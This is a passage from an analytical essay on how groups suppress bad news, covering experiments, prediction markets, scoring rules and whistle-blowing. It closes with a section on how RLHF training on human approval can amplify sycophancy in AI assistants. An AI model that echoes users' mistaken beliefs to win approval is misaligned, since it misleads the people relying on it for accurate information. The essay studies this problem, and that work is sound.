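Groups can reach more extreme views by pooling what their members know, but this should make their beliefs more accurate, and the beliefs of the bottom half became less accurate. Confirmation bias, or favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks, would have made pessimists stay pessimistic. Showing off is harder to rule out, because each person knew that a stranger could see his slider and may have raised it to look clever. But people didn't raise their estimates before being seen, and 71% said afterwards that the other person's beliefs had influenced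 theirs. Oprea and Yuksel still acknowledge that a version in which only one person sees the other's slider would be a better test.

Halfway through the three minutes, both members of each pair received the same hint about which half they were in, and they knew it was right 75% of the time. They gave good and bad hints equal weight, about as much as Bayes' rule requires. Yet within a minute or two, the same people gave a partner's opinion more weight when it was good news. Oprea and Yuksel's explanation is that people couldn't know how well a partner judged his own score, so they were free to decide that only the optimists were good judges.

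This could also help explain why so many experiments with individuals find no bias, since they usually tell participants exactly how accurate each piece of news is. It doesn't explain why the early experiments did find a bias, unless some people have trouble understanding what a stated accuracy means, as Oprea and Yuksel suggest. Marta rarely has such a figure at work, where she can't put a number on how much a cheerful colleague knows about battery cells.

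The hints brought average beliefs closer to those of people who had never seen another person's slider, but the people most influenced by their partners did not fully recover.

### Sharing good news and staying quiet about bad

In Oprea and Yuksel's experiment, the computer displayed participants' views, whereas members of a real team choose what to tell each other. *Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion* (Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval, 2024) studied teams whose members could share feedback about their own performance. Members shared good news more often than bad, and their teammates didn't account for this. Economists call this mistake selection neglect, which means treating the evidence one sees as if nobody had selected it.

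To see how it works, suppose that 100 of Marta's colleagues get their test results, half of them good and half bad.

| | Tell the others | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 colleagues with good results | 45 | 5 |
| 50 colleagues with bad results | 25 | 25 |

Marta hears 70 results, and 45 of them (64%) are good. If she takes these as typical, she will overrate the firm, even though nobody lied to her and she remembers everything correctly. She could avoid this mistake by considering the 30 people who said nothing, because 25 of them (83%) had bad results.

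In the standard theory of disclosure, listeners treat silence as a bad sign, so anyone whose news is better than the worst gains by sharing it, and selective sharing breaks down. Hagenbach and Koessler applied this theory to memory. Suvorov and colleagues' participants didn't treat silence as a bad sign.

As a result, teams became more confident than they would have been if members had shared feedback without bias. Members could then bet on the team's ability, and weaker teams made worse investment decisions. Extra confidence is riskier for a weak team because it encourages bets the team should refuse.

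Bénabou's model requires that people sometimes deceive themselves. In these teams, by contrast, the group can be deluded even if each member is honest with himself about his own result, because members share selectively and trust what they hear. Thaler's receivers were similarly trusting, since they made almost no allowance for how he paid the senders.

### Holding back facts because of what others will do with them

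People also hold back facts that have nothing to do with their own abilities. *Who Should Know What and Why?* (Ndiaye, 2026), an early draft, reports a study in which 1,200 American adults decided which true facts about immigration other people should see. Two of the four facts tend to favour immigration: immigrants have a lower crime rate and a higher labour force participation rate than people born in the United States. The other two tend to count against it: unauthorised border crossings were higher in the last five years than in the past, and first-generation immigrants have higher net costs for state and local governments.

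These participants, the senders, first learned all four facts. Each then decided how to divide $500 between a group that campaigns for more immigration and one that campaigns for less, knowing that Ndiaye would carry out one of these decisions. The sender then chose whether to pass on each fact to someone who had got it wrong or didn't know it. The receivers did not know that anyone was making this choice, so they could not have inferred anything from not being sent a fact.

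Half of the senders knew that their receivers would later divide $500 between the same two campaign groups. In an earlier study, information about immigration had raised signatures on a petition by 69%. All the senders also guessed the size of this increase, and Ndiaye then told half of them the answer.

| What the receiver does next | Senders learned the petition study's result | Passed on facts that suited their politics | Passed on facts that didn't | Gap |
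|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing political | No | 93.3% | 86.5% | 6.7 points |
| Divides the $500 | No | 95.2% | 81.9% | 13.3 points |
| Nothing political | Yes | 92.5% | 84.9% | 7.5 points |
| Divides the $500 | Yes | 92.5% | 82.9% | 9.6 points |

Most senders were willing to pass on even unwelcome facts, but they were less willing when the receiver was about to act on them. In the top half of the table, the gap between how often senders shared welcome and unwelcome facts doubles in that case. This is mainly because they withheld more unwelcome facts, although they had little room to share more welcome ones. Checking only for false statements would not detect this, because senders withheld facts rather than misstating them.

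In Ndiaye's headline result, the gap between facts that fully suit a sender's politics and facts that fully contradict them grew from about 8 to 16 points. That increase is for senders who didn't learn the petition study's result. Among those who did, the donation widened the gap by only about two points, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all senders who preferred one side, the gap grew from about 7 to 11 points, a clear increase but not a doubling.

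The effect was no stronger among senders who had just learned how persuasive facts can be. This is odd, because holding back a fact should achieve more when the fact is persuasive. But most senders already expected facts to change people's views, and learning the study's result changed their expectations only for the two facts that favour immigration.

The donation may also have made senders think about politics more, regardless of what they hoped to achieve. Ndiaye's conclusion that they were trying to influence the receiver's decision depends on assuming that this didn't happen. The difference between strong partisans and independents supports the conclusion. Strong partisans were selective even when it had no consequences, while independents became selective only when the receiver had money to give away.

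How much harm this does depends on how many sources a person has. At the rates in the second row, a receiver who relies on one sender misses an awkward fact 18% of the time. If three such senders decide independently, all three hold it back less than 1% of the time. So an engineer who alone decides what goes into a test summary can do more harm than one of many people discussing a news story, even if she is no more selective.

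### When talking reduces bias

Conversation doesn't always make biased beliefs worse. *Are Biases Contagious?* (Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which people had a reason to think badly of a stranger. One player, A, could split some money fairly with a partner, B, or keep most of it. In a second round, half of the Bs had the same choice, and the other half had to split the money equally. No B knew what A had done, and no A knew whether his B had a choice, so Bs could infer nothing about A from their own options.

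Chance decided which Bs could keep most of the money, so the two groups should have had the same information and outlook on average. But 62% of the Bs who could keep most of it thought that A had been selfish, compared with 42% of those who couldn't. The 20-point difference measures how much the opportunity distorted their beliefs. Thinking badly of A presumably made it easier to be selfish in return.

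Some Bs first chatted online with another B who had the same options and so faced the same temptation. Some also read two opposing opinions about how A had probably behaved before they chatted or said what they believed.

| Distortion in beliefs about A | Without a chat | After a chat |
|---|---|---|
| No outside opinions | 20 points | 7 points |
| Two opposing opinions shown first | 10 points | 16 points |

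Among people who had not read outside opinions, a chat between two people with the same temptation cut the distortion by 13 points. Among people who had read them, those who chatted were slightly more biased than those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the opinions changed the effect of chatting is stronger. Grunewald and colleagues conclude that hearing several views in advance lets self-serving beliefs survive a conversation.

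That is a fair reading, but the table doesn't show that outside opinions are harmful overall. People who neither read them nor chatted were the most biased group, and those who read them without chatting were half as biased.

Grunewald and colleagues had expected outside opinions to help people say unpopular things, much as Loury's moderates would speak more freely if others had spoken first. But the chats hardly differed in length, topics or how often each opinion appeared. The difference was in how far the two people's beliefs moved together. After reading the outside opinions, people seemed to give their partner less weight, particularly when the partner contradicted the convenient view. So the opinions probably gave people a reason to ignore what they heard rather than making them more willing to speak. The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't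 designed the experiment to identify it.

In both this experiment and Oprea and Yuksel's, people who wanted to believe something discounted a person who disagreed whenever they could. The slider made this easy from the start because it showed only a number, without reasons. A chat partner can give reasons, and chatting may also make people reluctant to sound suspicious of a stranger. This could explain why contact increased bias in the slider experiment and reduced it in the chat experiment. However, the experiments also differed in what participants wanted to believe, and it is more flattering to think oneself clever than to think a stranger selfish.

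Other research on groups is also mixed. Grunewald and colleagues cite several studies in which contact with other people could reduce plain reasoning errors on questions with a correct answer. But *Are more heads more motivated than one?* (2025) finds that groups and individuals started with similar beliefs, but groups became more pessimistic and less accurate as evidence came in. An earlier version of the paper concludes that self-serving motives did not drive the groups' lopsided reaction to news, while the later version says that discussion led to more motivated updating. For now, the experiment is better evidence that discussion can make a group less accurate than that it does so by protecting what members want to believe.

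### Pride in the group or hope of a reward

In the experiments so far, participants have mostly wanted to believe something about themselves or a stranger. Cacault and Grieder's experiment comes closer to the situation of Marta's colleagues, who want to believe in a shared project. They put people into random groups of four and gave everyone a 24-question IQ test. They then asked each participant how well the *other* members of her group had done, and paid for accuracy. Leaving out her own score matters because someone who overrates herself would otherwise seem to overrate her group.

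In one version, participants knew they belonged to a group and earned a bonus if its total score beat a rival group's. In another, they also designed a flag together and played two quick clicking games against the rivals. In the control version, nobody mentioned groups. Group members never spoke to each other, so they had no real evidence that their teammates were clever.

Belonging to a group made participants overconfident about it, even though the group had existed for less than an hour. Participants who identified with their group rated the other members more highly than participants in the control version did. They also gave more weight to good news about their teammates. They seemed to give less weight to bad news, but that result was only marginally significant.

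Cacault and Grieder attribute this to pride in the group. But the bonus also gave participants a reason to hope their teammates were clever, because clever teammates made them more likely to win it. The control version had neither a group nor a group bonus, so comparing it with the other two can't separate the effect of pride from that of hope. That would have required a version with the bonus but no group identity, or one with group identity but no bonus.

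Bénabou's model depends on hope, or anticipatory utility. The best evidence for its role in groups comes from *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes* (2025), which reports two studies. In the first, people were about as biased about outcomes they shared with others as about outcomes that affected only them. Letting them trade in a market, which should pool their private information, didn't reduce the shared delusion and may have made it slightly worse. In the second, anticipatory utility played a large part in the bias, and protecting one's self-image did not.

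This result conflicts with the experiments in Munich and Berlin, which showed no sign of anticipatory utility. Those experiments involved persuading strangers and risking other people's money, which gave participants other reasons to deceive themselves. The result is easier to reconcile with Thaler's finding that people don't distort good news about strangers' survival rates, since those participants had no stake in the answer.

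### Which experiments test Bénabou's mechanism

Bénabou's model requires more than a shared wish for something to be true. Members must also act on their beliefs, and their actions must affect one another's payoffs. Most of these experiments leave out at least one of these two conditions.

| Experiment | What people want to believe or have others believe | How another person's belief affects their own payoff |
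|---|---|---|
| Oprea and Yuksel | That they are clever | It doesn't |
| Grunewald and colleagues | That a stranger was selfish | The chat partner's belief doesn't |
| Cacault and Grieder | That their teammates are clever | It doesn't, although teammates' scores do |
| Suvorov and colleagues | That they and their team are able | Team members have a stake in the team's ability, but the results don't compare harmful with helpful overconfidence |
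| Ndiaye | That immigration is good, or that it is bad | The receiver may give money to a cause the sender supports or opposes |

Oprea and Yuksel's experiment therefore tests how people protect their self-image around others. Its pessimists had no reason to fear their partner's overconfidence, because the partner's mistakes did not lower their own payoff. They still became more optimistic, which shows that beliefs can spread even when people's payoffs do not depend on one another. So a spread of optimism through a firm like Marta's would not by itself support Bénabou's explanation.

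Ndiaye's experiment has the clearest link between one person's belief and another's interests, and the link changed what people did. But the senders knew the facts and had no need to deceive themselves. They were managing someone else's beliefs, as Marta would be if she left the two hot cells out of her summary for the investor. The experiment supports the idea that dependence on others leads to selective sharing, but it doesn't show that dependence leads to denial.

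Of the experiments discussed so far, the one with screams is the closest to the theory, because each person who avoided the news made things worse for the others. But it was about information avoidance, and participants couldn't pass on any news.

A small change to Oprea and Yuksel's design would bring it much closer to Bénabou's model. Each member of a pair could bet money that both are in the top half, and a losing bet could cost the bettor's partner $5 in some sessions and earn the partner $5 in others. Participants would have to wait weeks for the results, so that they have time to hope. If Bénabou is right, pessimists should shift their beliefs towards an optimistic partner's more readily when the partner's mistake will cost them money than when it will earn them money. If they only want to feel clever, the $5 should make no difference.

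## Separating rewards from the group's beliefs

Decoupling means making people's rewards independent of what the other members, or an evaluator, believe. The best way to do this depends on why people are suppressing bad news. If Marta is in denial because her colleagues' mistakes would ruin her, the firm can make her rewards depend less on their work. If she flatters Tomas because he grades her against his own impression, the firm can grade her on how the battery turns out. If she believes the test log but is afraid to mention it, the firm can protect or pay people who speak up. These remedies are poor substitutes for one another. For example, giving Marta a bigger share of her own results won't make her honest with a manager who rewards agreement.

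### Reducing shared fate

In Bénabou's model, harmful denial is more likely when members depend heavily on one another. So far, a quarter of Marta's payoff has come from her own work (α = 0.25). If only this share changes and her s stays at 0.3, collective realism can last if

(0.5 + 4α) / 4 ≥ 0.3

which requires α to be at least 0.175. Collective denial can last if

(0.5 + 4α) / (7.2 − 4α) ≤ 0.3

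which requires α to be no more than about 0.32. Below 0.175 only denial survives, and above 0.32 only realism does. Between those values the firm could settle into either. (With these numbers the model doesn't apply when α is below about 0.16, because people who knew only the original odds might not bother to work.)

The table shows what Marta gains by denying the bad log, in months of pay.

| Marta's own share (α) | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
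|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | +0.06 | +0.83 |
| 0.25 | −0.30 | +0.36 |
| 0.35 | −0.70 | −0.16 |

When her share rises from 0.25 to 0.35, her own mistake costs her 1.4 months' pay instead of 1, and her colleagues' mistakes cost her 2.6 instead of 3. Denial therefore costs her more, and the loss from her colleagues that it would let her ignore is smaller.

If the firm can't measure each person's work well enough to raise α, it could replace some of Marta's stake in her colleagues' work with fixed pay or shares in other companies, and leave the rest of her pay alone. Collective denial would end once the part that depends on colleagues fell from 0.75 to below about 0.58, a cut of less than a quarter.

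Being able to leave also helps, because someone who accepts the truth can then act on it. If Marta's colleagues are in denial, accepting the news is worth −3.9 to her and denying it is worth −3.54. If she could move to another job and escape the losses her colleagues will cause, she would rather face the truth, as long as moving cost her less than 3.54 months' pay. A pension she can take with her would therefore make her more realistic even if she never left.

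However, people in denial see no reason to sell their shares or look for another job. Enron's employees were free to move their pension money but mostly didn't. Like protection for dissenters, a limit on company shares in pension funds therefore has to be in place before the bad news arrives.

Making members depend less on each other can also backfire. When colleagues' optimism helps a member (θ_L is positive), Bénabou shows that this change makes him more likely to deny bad news, because their efforts soften it less. Suppose θ_L is 0.2 and everyone's s is 0.115. If each member's own share is a quarter, members accept bad news about 85% of the time. If the firm raises that share to a half, they always deny it. Continuing with such a weak battery takes more effort than it returns, so each member is on average 0.028 of a month's pay worse off than if everyone always accepted bad news. A firm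 should therefore find out whether its members' optimism hurts or helps their colleagues before it changes how it pays them.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Making Marta less dependent on her colleagues doesn't remove the bonus for agreeing with Tomas. The firm can remove that incentive by basing her bonus on how her reports compare with what happens, but some formulas would still reward her for misreporting. Suppose she thinks there is a 57% chance of a fault, and the firm pays her a month's salary multiplied by the probability she gave to whatever happens. She earns the most by saying that a fault is certain, which gets her 0.57 of a month's salary on average, compared with 0.51 if she reports what she believes.

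A proper scoring rule is a formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. One version of the quadratic rule pays

1 − (r − x)²

where r is the probability of a fault that she reports, and x is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. If she really believes the probability is p, reporting r instead costs her (r − p)² on average.

| Marta's report | Expected pay under the simple formula | Expected pay under the quadratic rule |
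|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a fault | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 57% (her true belief) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Exaggerating in either direction now costs her money, whatever Tomas thinks.

An engineer in denial would honestly report a 10% chance, though, and the rule would pay her for it until the fault was discovered. In principle, a large enough prize could also discourage denial. In Bénabou's model, someone who accepts the bad log is certain that the news is bad, while a habitual denier is 90% sure that it isn't. If the news is bad, the denier loses 0.81 of the prize. Marta gains 0.36 of a month's pay by joining colleagues in denial, so a prize of about 0.44 of a month's pay should stop her. It is doubtful that people's beliefs respond this way, since debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study stayed about as biased about the facts when the prize was ten times larger.

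### Prediction markets inside firms

A prediction market rewards accuracy by letting people bet against each other. A contract might pay $1 if the battery proves sound, so a price of 90 cents implies a 90% chance. Suppose Marta's colleague Ines thinks the chance is only 43%. She expects to gain 47 cents by selling the contract at 90 cents. If her colleagues were more realistic and the price were 50 cents, she would expect to gain only 7 cents. Other people's denial therefore makes realism more profitable in the market, even though it makes the truth harder to face in the rest of her working life.

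Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed large basic-materials company. An earlier version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), gives the details. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than those of the firm's expert forecaster, although chance alone could produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Google's markets beat forecasts based on its experts' estimates by a similar margin, with much stronger statistical evidence. But Google's experts were only helping to set up the bets, and may have taken less care than Ford's forecaster.

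Google's markets also overpriced the outcomes that were best for the company, by about 10 percentage points on average. For bets on whether projects would finish on time, they did so by about 24 points. For events outside Google, they underpriced the best outcomes by about 11 points. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success.

This optimism could be strategic, since an employee might bet on her own project to impress her managers. The prizes came to only $25–100 per active trader each quarter, so she would lose little by doing so. But some of the optimism seems to have been sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2% in a day, prices for good outcomes rose 3 or 4 points above their usual level, and the effect soon faded. New employees were also especially optimistic. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz,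 2008), an earlier study of Google's markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets, so employees' beliefs were not independent of the beliefs of those around them, even with a reward for accuracy.

The optimism at Google had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years that Cowgill and Zitzewitz examined. Experienced and successful traders bet against it, and unsuccessful ones tended to drop out. Many of the traders who corrected the prices knew the business but did not work on the project. A firm that let only the project team trade would lose their corrections.

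The harder problem is getting managers to accept a prediction market's forecasts. At a company-wide meeting, a senior Google executive admitted that the firm had missed its target for hiring another executive six quarters in a row, and that the market had forecast this. Management changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure.

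This looks like the curse of Cassandra, though the managers may have had other reasons. They may already have known about the trouble and wanted to protect morale, or worried about creating inside information that employees could use to trade shares. They may also have preferred that nobody could measure their performance so clearly.

Dan Schwarz, who started Google's second internal market in 2020, met more ordinary resistance. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, he recalls showing safety forecasts to a vice-president at Waymo, the self-driving car company. The vice-president said the forecasts would help divisions understand each other's data, then added that his own division was trying to restrict such information. Google's supply-chain managers mostly agreed that a market would improve their forecasts, but had little to gain from greater accuracy. Schwarz partly blames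 himself for not learning what managers needed. He found the same optimism in the second market. He concludes that competitors' actions are easier to forecast, because those forecasts don't embarrass anyone inside the firm.

### When the outcome comes late or never

Both scoring rules and markets need an outcome to compare forecasts with. It will be years before anyone knows how long Marta's battery lasts, and she may have left the firm by then. In Bénabou's model, long waits increase the weight that people put on hope and reduce the present value of anything they will receive at the end, which would include a prize for accuracy.

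A warning can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. If Ines forecasts a fault and Tomas cancels the launch, customers will never test the battery. Some proposed markets cancel all bets if the firm doesn't go ahead, so that prices reflect what people expect if it does. That makes the bets fair, but Ines then earns nothing for the warning that stopped the launch.

Firms can base rewards on an earlier result instead of the final outcome. Ford asked employees to bet on how focus groups would react to possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, because it would take years to learn how well the features sold. The earlier result has to be something the group can't influence. Ford later ran markets that paid traders based on the final market price, which made their rewards depend on the group's beliefs again. If everyone expects the price to end at 80 cents, a trader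 who knows the feature will fail can't profit by selling at 80.

### Scoring reports against other reports

When there is no outcome to use, the firm can still compare reports with each other. Paying for agreement would repeat Tomas's mistake. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose peer prediction, which uses other people's reports without rewarding agreement.

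We can restate their example with batches of batteries instead of their products. Half of all batches are good and half are poor. A test on one battery passes 85% of the time if the batch is good and 45% of the time if it is poor. Marta's test fails. Her batch is now more likely to be poor, but the next engineer's test on the same batch still has a 54% chance of passing. If the firm paid the two engineers for matching reports, Marta would report a pass.

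Under peer prediction, the firm turns her report into a forecast of what the other engineer will report. If she reports a failure, it forecasts a 54% chance that the other engineer will report a pass. If she reports a pass, it forecasts a 71% chance, which would be correct if her test had really passed. The firm then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Miller and colleagues use the logarithm of the forecast probability of the other engineer's actual report. These scores are always negative, but the firm can add a fixed amount to everyone's pay.

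The table shows Marta's expected score after her test fails.

| What she reports | The other engineer is honest | The other always reports a pass | The other always reports a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | −0.75 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Failure | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.78 |

If the other engineer is honest, Marta does best to be honest too, even though she expects to disagree with him, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if everyone always reports a pass, nobody gains by reporting a failure, so always reporting a pass is also an equilibrium, even though the reports then contain no information. Engineers who always report a pass even get a higher reward (−0.34) than honest engineers, who average about −0.63.

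This is a serious weakness at a firm like Marta's, where people can talk over lunch and all want the batteries to pass. Miller and colleagues had in mind settings such as online reviews, where strangers would find it harder to coordinate.

The method can also reward engineers for running the test, since one who runs it expects a higher score than one who guesses. With these numbers the difference is only about 0.024 points. If running a test takes effort that Marta values at €50, the firm would have to pay her about €2,100 per point to make it worthwhile. Her pay could then vary by nearly €1,900 depending on what one colleague reports, which few employees would accept. Averaging her score over many tests or several colleagues would reduce the variation.

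The firm also has to know how often good and poor batches pass tests. Miller and colleagues suggest that the organiser could estimate these rates from past reports. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a method that uses predictions from the participants instead. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The method, known as the Bayesian truth serum, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

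Suppose many engineers test the same batch. Those whose tests pass predict that 71% of the others will report a pass, and those whose tests fail predict 54%.

| Batch | Predicted share of failures, on average | Actual share of failures | Answer that earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 32% | 15% | Pass |
| Poor | 38% | 55% | Failure |

After her test fails, Marta thinks there is a 79% chance that the batch is poor. She therefore expects a report of failure to earn the reward, although she still expects most tests to pass. Prelec's method thus removes the advantage of siding with the majority, but it can fail in the same way as peer prediction. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, no answer is more common than predicted, so nobody gains by telling the truth.

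Tests have produced mixed results. In an online experiment published by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues in 2014, players of a repeated peer-prediction game learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Most players were truthful when their pay did not depend on a peer's report. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012. Psychologists who knew that the method would determine a donation to charity admitted to more questionable research practices than those without this incentive. The admissions were embarrassing, so the extra ones were probably true. But the respondents took part only once and could not coordinate. Simply hearing that a method could reward truthfulness may also have made them more honest.

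Both methods are designed for people who know something and might not report it. They can't detect a belief that everyone has adopted sincerely. If all the engineers have persuaded themselves that the rig caused the test failures, they will honestly report passes and earn high scores.

### Making it safer to disagree

People who keep quiet about something they know are often waiting for someone else to speak first. Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese (2002), in *Collective Silence and Individual Voice*, describe this as a game. Suppose Marta and Ines both approved a faulty battery, and an inspector is asking questions. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both stay silent and 2 if both talk. If only one talks, she gets 3 and the other gets 1. Neither wants to talk first, but once one talks, the other does better by talking too.

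In a larger group, the first few people to talk cause most of the damage. After that, staying silent no longer protects anyone, and the last to stay silent risk the heaviest blame, so the silence can collapse quickly. The first to talk tend to be those with the least to lose. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest and financially weakest of the big American tobacco companies, agreed to release long-secret research on the harm done by cigarettes. In 1975 Johnson's Wax broke with other aerosol makers by giving up propellants suspected of damaging the environment. It had used them in only two of its dozens of aerosol products, while some makers of toiletries used them in almost everything.

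An outsider who wants the truth can reward the first person to talk, as prosecutors do when they offer immunity. But if this reward is the only incentive, one person may take it while everyone else stays silent. Parson and colleagues explain that people will talk regardless of what others do if early talkers gain a large reward and the last holdouts face a penalty.

At Marta's firm, speaking up would help the group as well as outsiders. As with Loury's doubters, early speakers bear most of the penalty, and the group gains little until enough people have spoken to be heard. Defending a messenger also takes courage, since the defender may share the punishment. Parson and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding early speakers, or at least reducing the penalty they expect. They present these ideas as conjectures and illustrate them with cases but don't test them. The ideas apply only if people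 still know the truth.

There is some evidence that rewards work. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistle-blowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. These awards also require a crime and a sum to recover, so an engineer who thinks her colleagues are honestly mistaken about a battery would get nothing.

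Anonymity makes speaking up less risky without requiring a payment. In Loury's account, people censor themselves because listeners draw conclusions about their loyalties from what they say, and anonymity also prevents this. But listeners then can't tell whether a warning about a battery comes from an expert or someone with a grudge, and if only two people tested the battery, everyone can guess who wrote the warning. A firm could also keep reports sealed until several people had filed one about the same problem, so that nobody would be alone in raising it.

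Other organisations appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the majority. The role gives some protection to an appointee who has real doubts, because nobody can hold her arguments against her. But her objection alone is not evidence of a fault, since she would have objected to a sound battery too. If a sincere engineer objects to 60% of faulty designs and 5% of sound ones, her objection raises a 10% chance of a fault to about 57%, as much as the bad log did. If an assigned critic objects to every design, the chance stays at 10% unless she finds facts her colleagues can check.

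In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned and sincere critics in small groups. Groups with someone who sincerely held the minority view produced more and better ideas than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. A firm that wants a devil's advocate should therefore try to choose someone who already has doubts.

### What shared pay is good for

When people share rewards, they are tempted to deny bad news, but anyone who accepts the news also has a reason to warn the others. Completely separating their rewards would remove that reason. If Marta accepts the bad log while her colleagues deny it, their mistakes cost her 3.9 months' pay, including her dread, so she has a strong reason to try to change their minds. If the firm halved her stake in their work, it would halve that reason too.

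Research on group decisions supports this second effect. Some people are naturally inclined to share what only they know, and some groups are more willing than others to listen and consider it. In a decision-making exercise, researchers found that pay based on the group's performance could make up for a lack of these qualities by leading less cooperative and less interested people to take part effectively. This finding may not extend to a firm whose survival is in doubt, because people in an exercise have little to fear. In the experiment by Suvorov and colleagues, members shared good news about themselves more often than bad, even though they had a stake in their team's ability.

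A firm can keep some of the benefit by separating rewards only for certain jobs. Marta's colleagues could keep a team bonus, while the people who test the battery earn the same whether or not it launches and receive extra pay for accurate forecasts. The others would then find those forecasts harder to dismiss. The timing of the team bonus also matters. A bonus that depends on the share price on launch day rewards the team for what investors believe then, including any false hopes the team has given them. If the firm pays the bonus after two years of sales, the team shares the cost of any fault that customers find.

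## AI systems trained on human approval

Developers train AI assistants partly on human approval, so an assistant's answers can be in the same position as Marta's reports to Tomas. If the people judging the answers like having their beliefs confirmed, training makes confirming answers more common. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to favour what the user or rater already believes or wants to hear over accuracy.

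### How the training works

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to imitate good answers, and usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer.

Suppose Marta tells an assistant that two cells overheated in a test, but that the rig must have been faulty. The assistant could agree with her, or it could point out that the log also fits a faulty design and suggest repeating the test.

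RLHF starts with human raters, who compare pairs of answers like these and pick the better one. Developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores determines how often raters should prefer the first answer:

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are equal, raters should prefer each answer half the time. If the first answer scores 1.1 higher, they should prefer it 75% of the time.

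Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The adjustment aims for the highest value of

average score − β × drift

Drift measures how much the answers' probabilities have changed, and β is the weight of the penalty. In the best trade-off, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

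If the agreeing answer earns b more reward than the other answer, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(b/β). Suppose the assistant would agree with Marta 25% of the time before training, or odds of one to three. If b/β is 1.1, training multiplies those odds by about three, so the assistant agrees about 50% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to show how training can enlarge a small bias. (Its β is the inverse of the one here.) For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, b is only about 0.41. The table shows how often the assistant then agrees with Marta.

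| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 95% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant agrees far more often than raters prefer agreement. Training changes little if the starting model hardly ever agrees with the mistake. For example, tripling the odds raises a 1% chance of agreeing to only about 3%.

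The formula assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. Counting raters' choices is also not enough to measure their bias. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average bonus for agreeing is then about −0.28, so mild training would make agreement rarer. But under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones.

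Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. RLHF can therefore make a system more or less sycophantic, depending on the question.

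### Where raters' beliefs enter

Raters who share a user's mistake will think the answer that agrees with the user is accurate, and raters who recognize the mistake may still prefer that answer because it seems kinder. Shapira and colleagues cite an influential 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

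Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person is certain to hold any false belief they stated in the question.

Collecting more ratings removes only the errors that differ between raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which raters work can bias many of their ratings in the same direction. Developers who look for disagreement among raters will then miss this shared bias.

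*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the preferred one is better or only more agreeable. This seems too strong, since reward models trained on such choices scored corrections higher than agreeable answers on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested.

### What carries over from the models of human groups

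Prendergast's yes-man model fits this training closely. Marta slants her report toward Tomas's impression because her bonus depends on it and his remarks hint at it. An assistant's score depends on what raters think, and the user's question often contains a similar hint. If Marta had asked the assistant only what makes battery cells overheat, it would have had no opinion of hers to echo.

Weakening the penalty, like raising Marta's bonus, moves the answer further towards what the evaluator thinks. Developers also face Tomas's dilemma. They need ratings to make answers useful in ways no automatic check can measure, just as he needs the bonus to get Marta to run the tests.

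However, Marta has to guess what Tomas thinks and decide to slant her report. Training doesn't require such a decision, because it makes the kinds of answers that score well more frequent, whatever process inside the system produces them.

Bénabou's theory of denial gives no reason to expect an AI system trained with RLHF to deny bad news. The people in his models suppress bad news because they feel hope or dread while they wait for an outcome, or because they dislike learning it early. RLHF rewards the text of an answer, not a hopeful belief held until the outcome arrives, and the system bears none of the losses that other people's mistakes cause. As a side effect, training could still change what the system represents.

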